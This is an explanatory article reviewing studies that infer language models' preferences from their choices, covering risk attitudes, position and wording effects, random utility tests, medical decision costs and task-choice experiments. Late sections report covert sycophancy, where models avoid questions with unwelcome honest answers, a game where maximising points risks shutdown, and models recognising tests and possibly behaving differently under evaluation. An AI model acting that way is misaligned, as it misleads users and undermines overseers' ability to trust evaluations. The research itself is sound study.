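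Adding a clearly inferior option to a menu can change how a model chooses between the other options. An earlier version of the training hit both targets about as accurately when the model chose between two portfolios. Buchanan and Foster then added a third portfolio that was plainly worse than the other two. Under the softmax formula with a stable utility function, this should not affect the odds between the original pair. For the nearly indifferent version, the average score on this test corresponds to a change in those odds by a factor of about 4.6, a problem that the accurate estimate of *β* had not revealed. They had to penalise such effects during training to bring the factor down to about 1.1.

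### Putting choices into prompts

Most language models have had no such training, so researchers have to infer any utility function from their answers alone. *Revealed Rationality* proposes giving the model a role, a list of prices and an income, asking it to divide the income among the goods, and repeating this with different prices. If the prices are random and the model always spends its whole income, exact ties almost never occur, so a consistency index of 1 means that the choices satisfy GARP. In general, an index of 1 doesn't guarantee this.

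*Revealed Rationality* describes an early study, from 2023, in which Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budgets involving risk, payments at different times, sharing with others, and food. Its average consistency index was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people score in comparable experiments. However, there were relatively few budgets, each with only two goods, which left limited opportunity for inconsistent choices.

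Later results are more mixed. Wen found in 2025 that telling a model to act as an "economist" or a "biotechnology expert" made its choices substantially less consistent with GARP. Tak and colleagues reported in 2026 that models often violate the axioms of expected utility, though less often when they reason longer before answering.

Buchanan and Foster also tested 12 unmodified models from developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All were risk-averse, with *β* ranging from 0.0031 to 0.0114. When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, every model favoured it.

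The order of the options mattered too. When the two portfolios were identical, several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, put almost all of their probability on one of the two letters. This is harmless when the portfolios are the same, but it can decide the choice when they are nearly equal in value. Among the seven models whose scores Buchanan and Foster could read, position never decided the choice when one portfolio was better in both return and risk. It decided 14% of choices in which a higher return came with more risk, and 42% of choices between portfolios that were equally good according to the fitted utility.

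An observer who ignored the order of the options would be assuming the wrong planner. For Alibaba's Qwen 3 14B, listing an option first had the same effect on its choices as an extra 2.2 percentage points of expected return. Buchanan and Foster presented every pair in both orders and combined the results, which cancels any constant advantage of one position. Asking the models to explain their reasoning first did not solve the problem, and for Llama 3.1 8B it raised the advantage of the first position from about 4.5 percentage points of expected return to about 14.

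The wording of the question is harder to cancel out. Buchanan and Foster asked about the same portfolios in a compact, table-like layout and in slightly different sentences. The estimates of *β* for four of the models were:

| Model | Standard wording | Compact layout | Different sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
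| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.00015 | 0.0058 |

Gemma's attitude to risk barely changed, while Llama's estimate fell to a sixtieth of its original value in the compact layout. In the earlier choice between portfolios returning 10% and 14%, the riskier one has the higher utility if *β* is below 0.0025. Llama's fitted utility therefore favours the safer portfolio with the standard wording and the riskier one in the compact layout. Qwen's preference also reverses, but when the sentences are changed. Within each wording, both models ranked portfolios almost without contradiction, so a consistency test that used only one wording would have missed these reversals.

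### Eighteen watches and 8,807 menus

A language model that gives different answers to the same question may still have stable preferences in a looser sense. It might draw a ranking of the options at random each time from a fixed probability distribution over rankings, which economists call a *random utility model*. The softmax formula is a special case, so choices can violate it and still fit some random utility model.

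Suppose a language model picks watch A over watch B 30% of the time. If random utility describes its choices, it can't pick A more than 30% of the time when watch C is also available, because any ranking that puts A first among the three also puts it above B. The softmax formula also requires C to reduce the shares of A and B by the same proportion, while random utility in general allows C to take its whole share from B.

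Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026), in *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*, applied the full set of such conditions to two recent language models, GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The 8,807 menus, drawn from 18 Apple Watches, included every pair, every set of three and a 3% sample of the larger sets. Each model chose from each menu 2,000 times, with the order of the watches shuffled, for a total of about 17.6 million choices per model.

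The calculation is difficult because there are more than six quadrillion ways to rank 18 watches. Earlier methods had not finished after 24 hours, while the new method took about two minutes per language model. The new method finds the random utility model closest to the observed choice frequencies and measures the distance between them. If the choices fit a random utility model, the distance should be zero apart from sampling error. It was 13.4 for GPT-6 Luna, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.9 to 14.8, and 7.2 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, with an interval of 5.5 to 9.0. The test rejected random utility for both.

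Since the order was random, a simple preference for the first position doesn't explain the result. The models might weigh different features depending on which other watches are on the menu, but the test doesn't identify the cause. With so many choices, the test can also detect departures too small to matter in practice. Chang and colleagues showed that no fixed mix of rankings describes these models exactly, but not how well such a mix would predict their choices.

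### Estimating beliefs and costs together

The watch experiment involved no uncertainty about outcomes. When outcomes are uncertain, as in the umbrella example, choices alone may not separate beliefs from preferences. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by asking language models for their beliefs separately.

Yamin and colleagues used four medical tasks, in which a model judged from a description whether a patient had structural heart disease, diabetes, or a particular condition behind a child's fever or an infant's crying. In one conversation, the model gave the probability that the patient had the condition. In another, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or said it couldn't decide, which counted as deferring. They then estimated how large a penalty the model acted as if it faced for a false alarm, a missed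 case and a deferral.

Suppose a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, and deferring is half as bad as a false alarm. If *p* is the probability that the patient is ill, the expected losses are 1 − *p* for diagnosing, 4*p* for ruling the condition out and 0.5 for deferring. The best decision is to diagnose when *p* is above 50%, rule the condition out when *p* is below 12.5% and defer in between. An observer who knows *p* for each patient can infer the losses from these thresholds. Yamin and colleagues allowed for noise with the softmax formula. Their method identifies the ratios between the losses, but not their absolute size.

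The method assumes that the model bases its decision on the probability it reports. Random errors in the reports made little difference. When Yamin and colleagues added noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10% on average, the estimated ratios typically changed by no more than 2.5%. Systematic errors would matter more. Suppose a model that can't defer starts diagnosing illness when it puts the odds at 1 to 4, and so treats a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm. If it reports twice the odds it acts on, the observer will see it switch at 1 to 2 and infer that it treats a missed case as only twice as bad.

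The next table shows how often each model's decision was the best one according to its reported probability and a given set of costs. The first column of figures uses the costs that the model said it would apply. The others use costs estimated from its decisions, first with the ordinary question and then with the model's own probability included in the question:

| Model | Stated costs | Estimated costs | Estimated costs, probability included |
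|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The models' descriptions of their own priorities predicted their decisions poorly. They tended to exaggerate the weight they gave missed cases relative to false alarms. The comparison somewhat favors the estimated costs, because Yamin and colleagues chose those costs to fit the decisions. A high match can also be easy to achieve. In some tasks, models given the ordinary question almost always deferred, and a very low cost of deferring is enough to explain that.

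A harder test is whether the estimates predict the effect of a change. Yamin and colleagues told the models which costs to apply. The estimated ratios usually moved in the right direction, but often by too little or too much. With GPT-5, they moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of cases at high reasoning effort and 25% at minimal effort. This happened most often with DeepSeek R1.

Yamin and colleagues also predicted how much each instruction would reduce the harm from bad decisions, assuming that the model fully adopted the new costs and kept its beliefs. The correlation between predicted and actual improvements was 0.56. It rose to 0.91 when they replaced the requested costs with costs estimated from the model's decisions after the instruction. Those estimates were available only after the fact, so the higher correlation isn't evidence that anyone could have forecast the improvements.

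The language models' response to better information was even harder to predict. Yamin and colleagues gave them accurate probabilities and predicted the improvement by changing the beliefs in the structural model while holding its costs fixed. The correlation between predicted and actual improvement was −0.26, so larger predicted gains tended to go with slightly smaller actual ones. The language models had also changed how they weighed the outcomes, acting as if deferring were more costly once a question included a probability.

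This is a serious problem for a structural model because the objective that fitted the choices changed along with the beliefs. The estimated costs summarized reasonably well how a model answered one kind of question, but they didn't transfer to the same question with an extra line of information.

### Making models do what they choose

In all these experiments, the model's answer had no further consequences for it. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made models carry out the tasks they chose. In three experiments, they tested 20 models from 10 providers, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

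In one experiment, language models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting 20 temperatures or 40. Three kinds of task were tedious (converting temperatures, converting numbers to Roman numerals, and sorting words alphabetically) and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors, and joke expansions of acronyms). For answers of the same length, models generally chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative. This gap tended to be wider in more capable models. Among the nine models that always reason before answering, its correlation with a general index of capability was 0.83.

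In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Wang and colleagues took 180 questions from the website Quora, in nine categories. They added 20 "leisure" questions, which they wrote to match what models produce when told to write whatever they like. Of 400 such essays, 84% were contemplative, often about memory or attention. Nearly every model favoured the leisure questions most, followed by requests to explain a concept and to solve a technical problem. All the models tended to avoid questions that asked for ethical judgements or product recommendations. The gap between the most and least popular categories was typically large enough for a model to choose the most popular one 97% of the time.

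Wang and colleagues' estimates also imply that, given two otherwise similar questions, a model picks the one whose honest answer is likely to be unwelcome only about 14% of the time. They call this covert sycophancy because the model avoids giving bad news rather than flattering the user.

The remaining experiment used 180 work tasks from GDPval, a benchmark based on real occupations. Models tended to prefer professional, scientific and technical work and to avoid real estate. The correlation between two models' rankings was typically 0.5 to 0.6, lower than the 0.79 for the question categories.

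More capable models also made choices that formed cycles less often. On the questions, the correlation between capability and the frequency of cycles was −0.67, or −0.60 after Wang and colleagues excluded models with a strong preference for one position. For the work tasks, the correlation after the same exclusion was only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

The choices are clearer than the reasons for them. A model that picks the shorter list of conversions may be avoiding tedium, or it may be avoiding mistakes, which are more likely in a longer list. Giving the model a reliable calculator could help distinguish these explanations, since it would remove the risk of mistakes but not the repetition. The leisure questions, unlike the others, are based on text that models wrote. Models also preferred well-written questions in general, so style may account for some of the effect. Wang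 and colleagues acknowledge that features correlated with their labels could explain the results.

It is also unclear what a model gives up when it makes a choice. Someone who agrees to convert 160 temperatures gives up an evening. Producing a longer answer is a drawback for a model only if its objective treats it as one, and the experiment was partly meant to find out whether it does. Having the model carry out the task at least ties each answer to something it then does, unlike asking about hypothetical outcomes.

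### Stable objectives or effects of the prompt

Researchers disagree about what consistent choices by a language model show. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between described outcomes, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or receiving a kayak. More capable models chose more consistently and decisively. Mazeika and colleagues took this as a sign that value systems emerge as models improve, and some of the values they found were unappealing.

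In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) accept that several studies have found behaviour consistent with expected utility, but they do not think this is enough evidence to treat language models like the agents in economic theory. They note that the models are trained on economics textbooks and accounts of how people behave, so a model may choose consistently because it has learned what consistent choices look like. They also cite work by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell that challenges the idea that models have stable preferences that users can steer.

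More of the usual consistency tests won't show whether a model's preferences come from the prompt or from the model itself. If a prompt leads a model to answer like a cautious financial adviser, it may choose cautiously from hundreds of menus, and some utility function will fit all of those choices. The same would happen if the model were cautious by nature. The two explanations predict different choices only when the prompt changes.

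The evidence from changed prompts mostly favours the sceptics. Llama 3.1's attitude to risk depended heavily on the layout of the question, assigned roles made choices less consistent, and adding a probability changed how models weighed medical errors. But Gemma 4's attitude to risk survived rewording, and Wang and colleagues found clear preferences between questions even when models had to answer the ones they chose. Many models seem to have a fairly stable ranking within one kind of prompt, but researchers can't yet assume it will carry over to another. More capable models may also be more stable across prompts, but the evidence linking capability to consistency comes mostly from tests within a single format.

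A developer whose product always uses the same prompt may not need to settle the dispute, because a utility function fitted to that prompt can predict the product's behaviour well enough. Predicting what the model would do with a different prompt, or with access to tools and money, requires settling it.

The most direct test would be to estimate a model's preferences from what it says and then check whether those preferences predict its actions when it has to give something up. *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) takes a step toward this test. As Wang and colleagues describe it, a model plays a game for points, but earning the maximum brings a penalty such as being shut down. A model that preferred to avoid the penalty would have a reason to stop short of the maximum. Wang and colleagues still classify this as a study of stated preferences.

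In 2026, Zhou and Ackerman tried to use models' preferences as incentives for better work and found no reliable effect. This could be because the stated preferences had little influence on action, but it could also be because the models were already doing their best or didn't believe the reward would follow. The result therefore counts against stable objectives without ruling them out.

Experimenters could run a cleaner test by planting a preference in a model. For example, they could use questions about portfolios to train it to have a particular attitude to risk, then ask it to buy insurance or manage a budget, using prompts written in a different style. Because they would know the intended objective, they could tell whether the model had learned a general attitude to risk or only how to answer questions about portfolios.

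Any such test has to allow for models that recognise it as a test. Wang and colleagues note that recent models often do, and that this could have affected their results. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its choices there reveal how it behaves in tests, and collecting more of them won't show what it does in ordinary use. Wang and colleagues think their design is less vulnerable than most, because models have to work on the tasks they choose and it is far from obvious which choice a tester would want. Even so, a model could guess that a tester hopes to see thoughtful or creative choices. In the experiment with work tasks, the researchers also cut off every answer after 300 tokens, a few paragraphs of text. The models weren't told about this limit, but one that suspected it would have had little reason to avoid a long task. One way to measure the difference between behaviour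 in tests and in ordinary use would be to compare test results with records of what the same models do for real users.
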